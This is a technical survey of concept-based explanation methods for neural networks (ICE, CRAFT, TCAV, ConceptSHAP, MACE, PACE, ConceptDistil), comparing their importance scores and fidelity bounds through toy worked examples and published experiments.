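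At earlier layers, ICE also approximates the head, because the slope varies from input to input and ICE uses an average. Suppose the head multiplies the first two entries and the user averages over two activations, (3, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 1). The slope along A equals the second entry, so it averages 3, and the slope along B equals the first entry, so it averages 2. For the first activation, ICE's contributions would be 3·3 = 9 and 2·2 = 4, which add up to 13, although the output is 6. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last layer for this reason.

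### How much ICE's reconstructions lose

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity by the share of images for which the original network and the reconstruction predict the same class, and by the relative error in the correct class's logit, which would be 1/7, or about 14%, for the toy input. They tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and another on 200 bird species, using 5 to 50 concepts per class.

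PCA had the best fidelity and k-means the worst. NMF was close to PCA at first but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the reconstructed activations lowered accuracy by 2–5% for both NMF and PCA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one could deploy the approximate model when accurate explanations matter more than this loss. Its explanations would have no fidelity error, because they would describe the model in use.

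The drop in accuracy is small compared with the large reconstruction errors that Fel and colleagues found in similar networks. One likely reason is that accuracy depends only on whether the right class has the highest logit. Agreement on the predicted class is therefore a weak check on importance scores, because the scores divide up a logit that can change a lot without changing the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues also considered only the top five classes as candidates, so there were fewer ways for the predictions to differ.

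In their human study, 157 people did the same kind of matching task as in the HU-MCD study, where random guessing would get 20% of matches right. The table shows the share of correct matches.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

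NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than k-means only with Inception-V3. The study excluded participants who did worse than chance, which raises the averages somewhat. It also used images in which the target concept was especially strong, so typical images may be harder.

The method with the smallest fidelity error therefore produced the concepts that people found hardest to recognise. Fel and colleagues also found that PCA's directions changed far more than those of NMF or k-means when concepts were extracted from different subsets of the data. PCA can also reconstruct an activation with negative entries at a layer where the network never produces them. A nonlinear head's output may be unpredictable for such an input, although the sum remains well behaved with a linear head.

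### CRAFT: explained variance

In *CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) also use NMF but change how concepts are found and scored. They object that the gradients of large vision networks are noisy, and that TCAV's derivatives get noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output. They instead vary the amount of each concept and measure how much the output changes.

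CRAFT looks for a class's concepts in the images that the network assigns to that class, including misclassified ones. It cuts random crops from these images, averages each crop's activations over locations, and factorises the averaged activations. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This recursion can separate sub-concepts that the later layers have merged.

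To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by its own random mask, a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The original head then processes the altered reconstruction and returns an output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance of Y as mᵢ changes while every other mask stays fixed, averaged over the possible values of the other masks. The denominator is the variance of Y when all the masks change. The method estimates the index from a sample of evenly spread mask values, according to an appendix to the conference version, *CRAFT* (2023).

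In the toy classifier, the masked reconstruction has a logit of Y = 6m₁ + 2m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the masks for A and B. A uniform mask has a variance of 1/12, so A adds 36/12 to the variance of Y and B adds 4/12. Their Sobol indices are 36/40 = 0.9 and 4/40 = 0.1. A's contribution is three times B's, but its index is nine times as large. With a linear head, each index is the squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions, which magnifies large effects.

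Squaring also removes the sign. If B lowered the logit by 2 instead of raising it, its index would still be 0.1. If the third axis were also a concept, its contribution of −1 would give it an index of 1/41, or about 0.02. A reader might think this concept slightly supports the class, although it lowers the logit.

Sobol indices are more useful when the head is nonlinear, because they include interactions. If the head multiplies the first two entries, the masked output is 6m₁m₂. A and B each cause 3/7 of the variance alone, and the remaining 1/7 comes from their interaction. The total index counts this shared part for both concepts, so each gets 4/7. These add up to 8/7, so total Sobol indices, unlike ICE's contributions, don't divide the output into parts.

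The masks also determine which changes count as normal. They vary independently and always shrink a concept toward zero. In real images, wheels and windows may nearly always appear together, so a full-strength wheel with no window may be an unusual input for the head. The index then partly reflects how the head behaves on inputs that rarely occur.

### Testing CRAFT's importance scores

Fel, Picard and colleagues compared Sobol and TCAV rankings by removing concepts from the reconstruction, most important first, and recording how fast the logit fell. They also did the reverse, adding concepts back in order of importance. They used a ResNet50V2 and 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each of five random seeds. The Sobol ranking made the logit change faster in both tests, including when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorisation methods.

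The toy classifier suggests one reason. TCAV gives A and B the same score, so it doesn't determine which to remove first. The Sobol ranking puts A first, and removing A lowers the reconstructed logit from 8 to 2, while removing B would lower it only to 6. A score that keeps magnitudes therefore has an advantage in this kind of test.

The test also resembles the score it evaluates, because both change concept coefficients and pass the reconstruction through the head without the residual. A good result therefore shows that Sobol indices describe the reconstructed predictor well, but not how closely that predictor matches the original network.

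The experiment also doesn't establish that Sobol indices give the best possible ranking. If two concepts contribute 6 and −5 to the logit, their indices are about 0.59 and 0.41. With a third concept that contributes 2, the negative concept would still rank second. Removing it would raise the logit, but a ranking scores well on this test when removing its top concepts lowers the logit. In their 2023 work on unifying these methods, Fel and colleagues showed that four other scores achieve the best theoretical results on three tests of this kind when the concepts come from the penultimate layer. One of the four is the gradient times the coefficient, which equals ICE's contribution when the head is linear.

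A separate experiment tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's decisions. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then guessed its predictions for new images. The utility score divides their accuracy by that of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means no benefit. On a classifier of huskies and wolves with a known bias, CRAFT scored 1.53, ACE 1.15 and the best heatmap method 1.34. On a leaf classification task, the scores were closer, at 1.15, 1.05 and 1.13 in the same order. On a hard task with two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, and no method clearly helped.

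These results are for the whole explanation, including example crops and maps that show where each concept appears. Without the maps, CRAFT scored 1.38 on huskies and wolves, still ahead of ACE. But the two methods also find concepts differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of replacing TCAV scores with Sobol indices.

The recursion had a smaller effect. When 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts picked the odd one out of five crops, sub-concepts raised accuracy from 70% to 75% for the experts and from 61% to 67% for the non-experts. Only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time when asked whether a crop fitted better with it or with its parent.

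CRAFT acknowledges that NMF may not have a unique solution. Its results varied little between runs, but another run is not guaranteed to find the same concepts. As in MCD, a different set of concepts can change the scores even if the reconstruction is equally good.

### Sensitivity, contribution and explained variance

The entries below show how the scores change with the toy activation. They give the values for A and B in that order.

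| Activation | True logit | TCAV | ICE contributions | Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 7 | 100%, 100% | 6, 2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 100%, 100% | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| (3, 2, 10) | −2 | 100%, 100% | 6, 2 | 0.9, 0.1 |

In the second row, A is absent, but its TCAV score stays at 100% because adding some of A would still raise the logit. This makes TCAV suitable for testing whether a network is sensitive to a concept that a person has specified in advance. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron". An auditor looking for such a bias may care most about its direction, but TCAV does not measure how much of a particular prediction the concept accounts for.

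ICE's contributions are signed and measured in units of the logit, so they can explain why an image received a high or low score. Sobol indices are better for finding which concepts most influence the reconstructed output, particularly when concepts interact, but they don't show whether that influence is for or against the class. They also don't show its absolute size, because multiplying all the class weights by ten would leave every index unchanged.

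In the third row, only the residual changes. The logit falls from 7 to −2, but the scores stay the same. A user of ICE or CRAFT can detect this by comparing the reconstructed logit, which is still 8, with the true one, but TCAV has no reconstruction to compare.

Kůr and colleagues prove that when the decoder and head are both linear, as in ICE with a linear head, a concept's contribution is the same whether one adds the concept alone, removes it from the full set, or multiplies its coefficient by the gradient. In the toy classifier, all three methods give contributions of 6 and 2. The only remaining error is the gap between the reconstructed and true logits, which Kůr and colleagues bound using the reconstruction error.

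## Scoring concepts with a trained surrogate

ICE and CRAFT rebuild activations as weighted sums of fixed concept directions. ConceptSHAP, MACE and PACE train extra parameters to link concepts to the network, and ConceptDistil trains a replacement for the whole classifier. The extra parameters can capture relationships that a weighted sum would miss, but they can also reproduce the right output from a concept that the network uses differently or not at all.

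### ConceptSHAP's trained mapping

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) object that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and together still fall far short of explaining a network's predictions. Their method looks for a sufficient set of concepts, then uses a score called ConceptSHAP to divide the credit among them.

The method first turns each input into concept scores. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the fifth convolutional layer outputs 49 vectors of 512 numbers, each corresponding to a 164-by-164-pixel part of the image. The method scales every vector to length 1 and takes its dot product with each concept direction. It sets products below a threshold to zero, because a low product shows only that the part doesn't resemble the concept. It then scales each part's remaining scores to length 1 and joins the scores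 of all the parts.

The toy activation (3, 2, 1) has a single part. After scaling, its dot products are 0.80 with A and 0.53 with B. Both exceed a threshold of 0.2, and the second scaling changes them to 0.83 and 0.55. The activation (6, 4, 2) would get the same scores, although its logit is 14 instead of 7. The scores therefore cannot determine the size of a logit, but they may still be enough to pick the right class.

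A small neural network, ψ, then maps the concept scores back to an activation. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden units. The original head processes ψ's output as if it were a real activation. Training adjusts ψ and the concept directions but not the head. For an activation with 2,048 entries, the last layer of ψ has 500 × 2,048 weights, which is consistent with Kumar and Ahuja's count of about a million learned parameters. A linear head has 2,048 weights per class.

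Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the original head instead of training a new one. Training takes much less compute because only ψ needs fitting, and the result takes the network's own architecture and parameters into account. The second reason is weaker than it sounds when the head is linear, because ψ can output any activation. To get a logit of 7 from the toy head, ψ could output (3, 2, 1), (3.5, 0, 0) or (0, 7, 0). The head determines which activations give a logit of 7, but it doesn't stop ψ from producing one of them for any input. With 2,048 activation entries and 1,000 classes, ψ can usually produce any combination of logits too.

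### The accuracy-based completeness score

If v(x) stands for the concept scores of an input x, y for its correct label, g for the head and f for the whole network, the completeness of a set of concepts S is

η_acc(S) = [max over ψ of P(y = top class of g(ψ(v(x)))) − r] / [P(y = top class of f(x)) − r],

where r is the accuracy of random guessing. For example, suppose a network with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate, and the best mapping gives 82%. The score is (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.9. MCD's weight-based score needs only the class weights and the concept directions, but this one also needs labelled data and a training run. Since training may not find the best mapping, a low score can mean that concepts are missing or that ψ fits badly.

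Kůr and colleagues point out that the completeness score measures accuracy against the true labels, while their own measure, model completeness, is based on how well the concepts recover the network's outputs. The difference matters when the network makes mistakes. If a two-class network and its surrogate are both 90% accurate but misclassify different images, the completeness score is 1 even though the two disagree on 20% of the images.

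*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) analyses the simplest case, in which a single concept is present or absent and the prediction is yes or no. The accuracy term then depends only on how common the concept is and on the average prediction with and without it. If half the images contain the concept, and the network predicts yes for 90% of those and no for 90% of the rest, the term is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the network did not use the concept and responded to something that usually appears alongside it. Completeness therefore measures how well concepts predict an output rather than how the network uses them.

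ConceptSHAP also chooses its concepts for their predictive value, training the concept directions together with ψ to make the correct labels as likely as possible. The objective has two more terms, meant to make the concepts coherent and distinct to a human viewer. One pulls each concept toward the training patches that most resemble it, and the other pushes different concepts apart.

### Dividing completeness with Shapley values

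The exclusive-or example from the first section shows why the credit is hard to divide. With three random bits as the concepts, the full set has a completeness of 1 and every smaller set has a completeness of 0.

Scoring each bit by what it achieves alone would give three zeros. Scoring it by the loss when it is missing would give 1 for each, a total of 3 for a completeness of 1. Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead average a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could join the set. For a set C of m concepts, the ConceptSHAP value of concept i is

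sᵢ = sum over all S that exclude i of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η_acc(S ∪ {i}) − η_acc(S)],

where |S| is the number of concepts in S. With three bits, a bit adds something only when the other two are already present. The weight of that case is 2!·0!/3! = 1/3, so each bit gets 1/3 and the values sum to 1.

This is the only rule that meets four conditions. The values sum to the completeness of the full set, interchangeable concepts get equal values, a concept that never changes the completeness gets zero, and if a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two. The conditions determine how to divide η_acc, but not whether it is the right quantity to divide.

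Under the second condition, duplicates make an important concept look less important. If one concept gives a completeness of 1 and the set contains an exact copy of it, each scores ½. In an experiment on 50 animal classes, Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts and removed one of any pair whose directions had a dot product above 0.95, which left 53.

Fifty-three concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the values by regression on a sample of the subsets. *An Axiomatic Approach* notes that even one completeness score can take a long time to compute because it requires fitting ψ. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) similarly notes that ConceptSHAP, MACE and PACE require more computation as the number of training passes needed to learn the concepts grows.

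ConceptSHAP values are global. A class-specific version computes completeness on images of one class only, but neither version explains the logit of a single image. The values are shares of an accuracy score, so they also don't show whether a concept raises or lowers a class's logit.

### The experiments with ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues first tested whether their method finds the right concepts. They generated images containing up to 15 kinds of shape and gave each image 15 yes-or-no labels. Only five of the shapes affected the labels, through logical rules such as "shape 2 or shape 3 but not both". They had each method find five concepts, and eight people per method named the shape they saw in each concept's example patches.

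People identified all five relevant shapes with ConceptSHAP's method, compared with averages of 3.9 for PCA, 3.75 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. The methods ranked in the same order on an automatic measure of how well the concept directions separate the shapes, with ConceptSHAP's method scoring 0.98 and PCA 0.88.

These results concern the discovery of concepts and provide little evidence about the accuracy of the Shapley values. The dataset was also favourable because each shape appeared independently of the others. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a trained mapping credits a concept with the effect of something that merely occurs alongside it.

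An experiment on movie reviews compares the values with the network's behaviour more directly. The network classified reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The researchers then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the network's average prediction, which had been 0.516 before.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP value | Change in average prediction |
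|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism, such as "worst" and "awful" | 0.280 | −0.413 |
| 2: other negative wording, such as "not" and "too" | 0.306 | −0.152 |
| 3: remarks about the plot | 0.174 | +0.078 |
| 4: strong praise, such as "excellent" | 0.141 | +0.162 |

All four concepts moved the prediction in the expected direction, so the network responds to them. But their ConceptSHAP values don't rank them by the size of their effect on the output. Concept 2 has the highest value although concept 1 has by far the largest effect, and concept 3 ranks above concept 4 although its effect is half that of concept 4. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. If so, the values measure what they were designed to measure, which is each concept's contribution to accuracy over the dataset.

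The four published values also add up to 0.90, but the first Shapley condition requires them to add up to 0.97. Estimation error may explain the gap. Anyone who computes such values can run the same check.

### When activations are correlated

The rule 2a + ½b in the first section matched the toy network's outputs but not its weights, and a trained mapping can learn a similar rule from correlated activations. Suppose that the third entry of the activation always equals a third of the first in the data, as it does in (3, 2, 1). Given the coefficients a and b of the two concepts, a trained mapping can then learn to output (a, b, a/3), which is the exact activation. With the original head on top, the surrogate's logit is

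2a + b − a/3 = (5/3)a + b.

For a = 3 and b = 2, this is exactly 7. The fidelity error is zero on all the data. The additivity error is also zero, because the contributions of 5 from A and 2 from B sum to the logit. But under the network's own weights, A contributes 6. The surrogate merges A's 6 with the residual's −1 because the two never vary separately in the data.

If an experimenter sets the first entry to 0 and leaves the third alone, the activation is (0, 2, 1) and the network returns 2 − 1 = 1. The surrogate returns 2, as if the third entry had also dropped to 0. A surrogate that matches the network's outputs on the data may therefore use the concept differently from the network. More data would help only if it included inputs in which the two entries vary separately.

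The surrogate's score of 5 correctly measures the effect of the concept along with whatever accompanies it in the data. If removing a wheel from a photograph always lowered both entries, the logit would fall from 7 to 2, a drop of 5. The 6 measures the head's use of the first axis alone. A user who wants to edit the activation, or to predict what happens when the correlation breaks, needs the 6.

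This example illustrates only the mapping. The 5 is not a ConceptSHAP value, because ConceptSHAP discards the activation's length and divides an accuracy score, measured over a whole dataset, among the concepts. But its ψ can also fill in activation entries that the concepts don't cover, so a high completeness score doesn't mean the head uses only the named concepts.

The surrogate can even credit a concept that the head doesn't use. If the class weights were (0, 1, −1), the network's logit for (3, 2, 1) would be 2 − 1 = 1. The surrogate would compute b − a/3, which is also 1, and credit A with −1, although A's weight is zero.

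If the concepts are correlated, more than one surrogate may fit the data equally well. Suppose b is always two-thirds of a. The rules (5/3)a + b, (7/3)a and (7/2)b then all return 7 for the toy input and agree on the rest of the data. But they divide the logit between A and B differently, as 5 and 2, 7 and 0, or 0 and 7. The starting point of the training run, or a penalty on large weights, may decide which division the user sees.

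A fixed direction can also merge correlated entries. If ICE learned (1, 0, ⅓) as the direction for A, it would report the same contribution of 5. But a user could see that the direction includes the third axis. A two-layer perceptron can combine the entries differently for each input, which makes the merging much harder to notice.

The added flexibility may also help little when the original head is available. Kůr and colleagues used five methods to extract concepts from the last layers of a ResNet-50, then trained new heads to predict the network's outputs from the concept coefficients. The new heads lowered the error by at most about 9% compared with decoding the coefficients and passing the result to the original head. Most of the error came from information missing from the concepts, which a new head cannot restore.

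### MACE and PACE: concept embeddings

The Model Agnostic Concept Extractor, MACE, goes further than ConceptSHAP and takes its importance scores from a newly trained layer. Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020), in *MACE*, attached it between the last convolutional layer and the first dense layer of an image classifier. For each class, it learns a set of concepts in the following steps:

- A weighted sum of the convolutional channels produces a map of where the concept appears in the image.
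- A small network turns the map into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers meant to be the same wherever the concept appears. Training pulls together embeddings of one concept from different images and pushes apart those of different concepts.
- A dense layer multiplies the embeddings by learned weights to predict the probability that the original network gives the class.

If e_jk is the embedding of concept j for class k, and θ_jk is the matching part of the dense layer's weights, the concept's relevance is their dot product:

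r_jk = θ_jk · e_jk, with σ(r_1k + r_2k + …) ≈ the network's probability for class k.

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, relevances of 3, −1 and 0.2 add up to 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90. Without the first concept, the sum would be −0.8 and the probability 0.31.

These relevances divide up the log-odds of a class, which depend on the other classes' logits. Suppose the toy network has only two classes, with logits of 7 and 6. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.73, or log-odds of 1, so its relevances would need to sum to 1 instead of 7. If the second logit rose to 7, they would need to sum to 0, even though the first class's logit had not changed. MACE relevances are therefore not comparable with contributions to a logit, such as those of ICE or MCD.

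The training loss is also worth checking before reimplementing MACE. The published formula is the negative of the network's probability times the logarithm of the predicted probability. Used alone, this term is smallest when the predicted probability is 1 for every image. The standard cross-entropy has a second term that penalises predictions that are too high.

MACE ties the embeddings to the network by training another dense layer to rebuild the original first dense layer's output from them. It penalises differences in that output and in the final predictions after the remaining original layers. Removing either penalty made the explanations perform worse on a masking test. But the penalties apply to the embeddings, while the relevance weights θ are separate parameters that the original head never uses. An embedding could therefore preserve everything the head needs while θ weights it differently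 from the head.

Kumar and colleagues ran their main experiments on a VGG-16 fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of animal, with ten concepts per class. In the masking test, they hid every image region that MACE had marked as a concept and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. The drop was larger than with several heatmap methods at every masking threshold. This supports the choice of regions as a whole, though up to ten concepts together may cover more of the image than a heatmap marks, which could also explain the larger drop.

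The test does not evaluate individual relevance scores. In one example, hiding the ears barely changed the prediction, which the researchers attribute to the network compensating with other concepts. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the ears' relevance score were too high.

Other evidence for the relevances is partly a product of the training and pruning. Concepts belonging to an image's true class had higher average relevance than those of other classes, but the dense layer's training already rewards this pattern. The researchers had also pruned concepts with positive relevance for more than half of the test images, and concepts that rarely had positive relevance for their own class. On a dataset of scenes, pruning left only two or three useful concepts out of ten per class.

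Kumar and colleagues found that a background concept had very high relevance in most of the animal images they inspected, and they conclude that the background contributes strongly to the predictions. The network may depend on the background, but a trained layer could also learn, as in the toy example, that the background predicts the network's output, because animals tend to appear in typical surroundings. Replacing the background and running the original network on the edited images would help to distinguish these explanations.

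In the user study, 41 people chose the explanation that best helped them understand each prediction. MACE received 48.29% of the votes, and Excitation Backpropagation, a heatmap method, received 40.73%. The gradient-based heatmaps shared the remaining 11%. The study measured preference, so it cannot show whether the preferred explanations were accurate.

*PACE* (Kamakshi, Gupta and Krishnan, 2021) introduces a related method, the Posthoc Architecture-agnostic Concept Extractor (PACE). According to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), it trains a separate autoencoder for each class. The autoencoder compresses the convolutional features, maps them to concepts, and maps the concepts back to features. PACE detects a concept by comparing a concept vector with the embedding at each location of the image. In tests on two networks that classified animals and birds,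 people found over 72% of the concepts interpretable. This figure does not measure how well the concepts' importance scores describe the network.

### ConceptDistil: imitating the whole classifier

All the methods so far need access to a neural network's internals, but many classifiers for tabular data are not neural networks. LightGBM, for instance, combines many decision trees, so it has no activation space to search for concept directions and no head to apply to them. A concept explanation of such a model has to come from its inputs and outputs, and a surrogate for the whole classifier may be the only practical option. The same is true when a user can query a model but cannot see its weights.

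*ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) describes such a surrogate for fraud detection at an online retailer. One part predicts which concepts apply to a transaction, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history". The other part uses the same transaction to give each concept an attention weight. A concept's importance score is its predicted probability multiplied by its weight, and the surrogate's fraud score is the sum of these importance scores.

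Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions with concepts, and models trained on most of those labels then labelled about 460,000 other transactions. The surrogate learned to predict these labels and the original classifier's fraud score at the same time.

Bento and colleagues define fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's fraud score and the classifier's. ConceptDistil reached 91.4% for LightGBM and 97.1% for a neural network. The second figure may be higher because the surrogate is also a neural network. Both are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a surrogate that always answered 0.2 would have a fidelity of at least 90% if the classifier's scores all lay between 0.1 and 0.3.

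Training both tasks together raised fidelity but made the surrogate worse at recognising the concepts. When the researchers trained the concept part first and then froze it, fidelity for LightGBM fell to 88.1%, but concept recognition, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose from 76.4% to 78.1%. With joint training, the "suspicious email" prediction can track suspicious emails less closely if this helps the surrogate match the fraud score.

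The attention weights are also a problem because they depend on the whole transaction and can carry information that the concepts lack. Suppose the surrogate predicts two concepts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a fraud score of 0.70, while weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.30. The surrogate can match any score between 0.1 and 0.9 by changing the weights while the concept probabilities stay the same, so high fidelity is not evidence that the concepts explain the score.

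The weights are also positive and sum to 1, so no concept can have a negative contribution. In the analysts' labels, "good customer history" applied to 28% of legitimate transactions and 14% of fraudulent ones, so an analyst would expect it to lower the fraud score. ConceptDistil can only give it a small or large positive contribution.

For LightGBM, the alternative to a surrogate was to deploy a model that makes its decisions through concepts. At a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate transactions, such a model caught 60.6% of fraud, compared with 68.3% for LightGBM and 65.6% for the neural network. A surrogate keeps the better classifier in use. The neural network's weights were available, so a surrogate was optional, and the network's hidden layers could have provided a more direct check on the surrogate's scores. *SurroCBM* (2023) also uses a surrogate, but discovers concepts automatically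 instead of relying on human labels. It trains one surrogate to imitate several classifiers and requires that the concepts also be able to reconstruct the input data. That requirement may help the concepts cover new classifiers, but it doesn't show how any of the original classifiers uses them.

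## How far an approximate score can stray from the network

Kůr and colleagues derive limits on how far scores computed through a reconstruction can differ from the network's output. Their analysis covers methods with an encoder, which turns an activation into concept coefficients, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an activation. These methods include ICE, CRAFT, MCD and sparse autoencoders. TCAV has no decoder, so the limits do not apply to it directly.

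### Five errors

The analysis measures the gap between two functions p and q by their root-mean-square error over a set of inputs:

RMSE(p, q) = √(average over inputs x of ‖p(x) − q(x)‖²).

Kůr and colleagues apply this formula to five pairs. In the table, "decoded head" means the decoder followed by the network's original head. For the toy classifier with concepts A and B, the decoded head is 2a + b.

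| Error | First quantity | Second quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The activation | Its reconstruction |
| Fidelity error | The network's output | The decoded head's output |
| Model completeness error | The network's output | The best prediction that any function can make from the concept coefficients |
| Additivity error | The decoded head's output | The baseline plus the importance scores |
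| Attribution error | The network's output | The baseline plus the importance scores |

The baseline is the decoded head's output when every coefficient is zero.

All five are averages, so they can hide large errors on a few inputs. If a reconstruction gets the logit wrong by 10 on one input in a hundred and exactly right on the others, the fidelity error is only 1. Someone explaining a single prediction should compare the network's logit with the reconstruction's for that input.

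### From reconstruction error to fidelity error

The first result is a chain of two inequalities:

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two activations. For a single logit from a linear head, L is the length of the class's weight vector.

The right-hand inequality holds because the network and the reconstructed predictor share a head, so their outputs differ by at most L times the difference in their activations. This bound holds for every input, so it also holds for the averages. The left-hand inequality holds because the model completeness error is the lowest error that any function of the coefficients can reach, and the decoded head is one such function.

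In the toy classifier, dropping the third axis gives a reconstruction error of 1 and, as found earlier, a fidelity error of 1. The weights (2, 1, −1) have a length of √6, so the bound is about 2.45. The model completeness error is 0 only because there is a single input, so a function that always returns 7 matches the classifier's output.

Now suppose the third entry is 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half, while the first two entries stay at 3 and 2. The logits are then 7 and 5, but the concept coefficients are the same for both, so the best any function of them can do is return 6 every time. This gives a model completeness error of 1. The decoded head returns 8 every time, so it is off by 1 and 3, a fidelity error of √5, or about 2.24. The bound is √6 × √5, or about 5.48. A new head could lower the error from 2.24 to 1 by subtracting 2 from the output, but it could not remove the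 remaining error because the concepts do not contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of input apart.

The bound is loose here because it covers the worst possible direction of the residual, the part of the activation that the concepts miss. It would be exact if the residual pointed along the weights (2, 1, −1), but in the toy classifier the residual lies on the third axis, where the weight is only −1. When the residual is at right angles to the concepts, the limit based on MCD's completeness score is tighter because it uses only the part of the weights that the concepts don't cover. That part has length 1 in the toy classifier, so the limit for the original input is exactly 1.

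Anyone who can compute the reconstruction error can usually pass the same reconstructions through the head and measure the fidelity error directly. The bound is more useful as a reason to train concepts for good reconstruction, since reducing the reconstruction error lowers the bound on the other two errors. If the reconstruction is perfect, both of those errors are zero for any head.

Deploying the reconstructed predictor, as suggested for ICE, also removes the fidelity error. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier built to compute its logits from the reconstruction.

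### The first bound on a real network

Kůr and colleagues tested the bound on a ResNet-50, using three random samples of 25,000 ImageNet images. They used half of each sample to fit PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder, and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. They computed the errors on the other half.

At the penultimate layer, the fidelity error was 25–27% of the bound. The reconstruction errors were spread over many directions, and the head magnified them about 26% as much as it would errors in its most sensitive direction. When the experimenters split the network one step earlier, before it averages over image locations, the fidelity error was only 9–11% of the bound. Averaging partly cancelled the errors at the 49 locations, leaving about 38% of the error that would have remained if all 49 had been identical.

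These percentages hardly changed with the method or the number of concepts. Reconstruction error therefore predicted fidelity error well at a given layer of this network, although the bound overstated fidelity error by a factor of about four or ten. The same ratio may not hold for other networks.

Below the last layers, L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid value, but it can be far too high. For example, ten layers that each magnify differences by at most a factor of 2 would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, even if all real activation differences grow by far less.

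The model completeness error also cannot be measured exactly, because no experiment can try every function. The newly trained heads from the previous section, which lowered the error by at most about 9%, give only an upper limit on its value. With k-means at the penultimate layer, they did not lower the error. K-means gives the head little information beyond which cluster an activation belongs to, and the decoded head already returns the network's average output for each cluster.

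### From fidelity error to attribution error

The second chain concerns the scores:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error.

For each input, the attribution error is the gap between the network's output and the total of the baseline and the scores. The fidelity error is the gap between the network's output and the decoded head's output. The attribution error cannot exceed the fidelity error plus the gap between the decoded head's output and the total. The same limit holds for root-mean-square errors. In the toy example, the network's output is 7, and the decoded head's output and the total are both 8, so the attribution error is 1, all of it fidelity error.

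The fidelity and additivity errors on the right can also cancel. If the scores summed to 7 while the decoded head returned 8, the attribution error would be 0, although the other two errors would each be 1. Kůr and colleagues saw the errors partly cancel with their nonlinear decoder. Reporting the two errors separately is therefore safer than reporting only whether the scores add up to the network's output.

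The additivity error depends on the rule that produces the scores. Kůr and colleagues analyse three:

- Insertion adds one concept to the baseline and records the change in output.
- Occlusion removes one concept from the full set and records the drop in output.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the output along that concept.

The three rules agree whenever the decoded head is affine, as it is for ICE with a linear head, because a unit of a concept then changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present. The additivity error is zero, so the attribution error equals the fidelity error.

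In the ResNet-50 experiment, the four methods with affine decoders had additivity errors below 0.00002, but the fidelity error on the predicted class's logit was about 6. The experimenters used at most 50 concepts for images from all 1,000 classes, so methods that learn separate concepts for each class, such as ICE, may have lower fidelity errors.

### A head that multiplies two concepts

When the decoded head is nonlinear, the scores may not add up, even with a perfect reconstruction or the network's own parameters. For example, the multiplying head from the first section outputs 6 for concept values of 3 and 2. If those two concepts make up the whole activation, the reconstruction, fidelity and model completeness errors are all zero.

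Occlusion gives each concept the full output of 6, for a total of 12. Gradient-times-input also totals 12, because the slopes along the first and second concepts are 2 and 3, which gives scores of 3 × 2 and 2 × 3. Insertion gives both concepts a score of 0, because either concept alone produces an output of 0. The additivity error is 6 under all three rules, because occlusion and gradient-times-input count the interaction twice and insertion leaves it out.

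Two other rules give scores that do add up to 6. With Shapley values, the concept added first contributes 0 and the second contributes 6, so each gets 3 when averaged over both orders. Integrated gradients averages the slope for each concept along a straight path from zero to the actual values, then multiplies that average by the concept's coefficient, which also gives 3 and 3.

The table adds a third head, which outputs a + b − 4 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the scores for values of 3 and 2.

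| Decoded head | Output | Insertion | Occlusion | Gradient-times-input | Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 8 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
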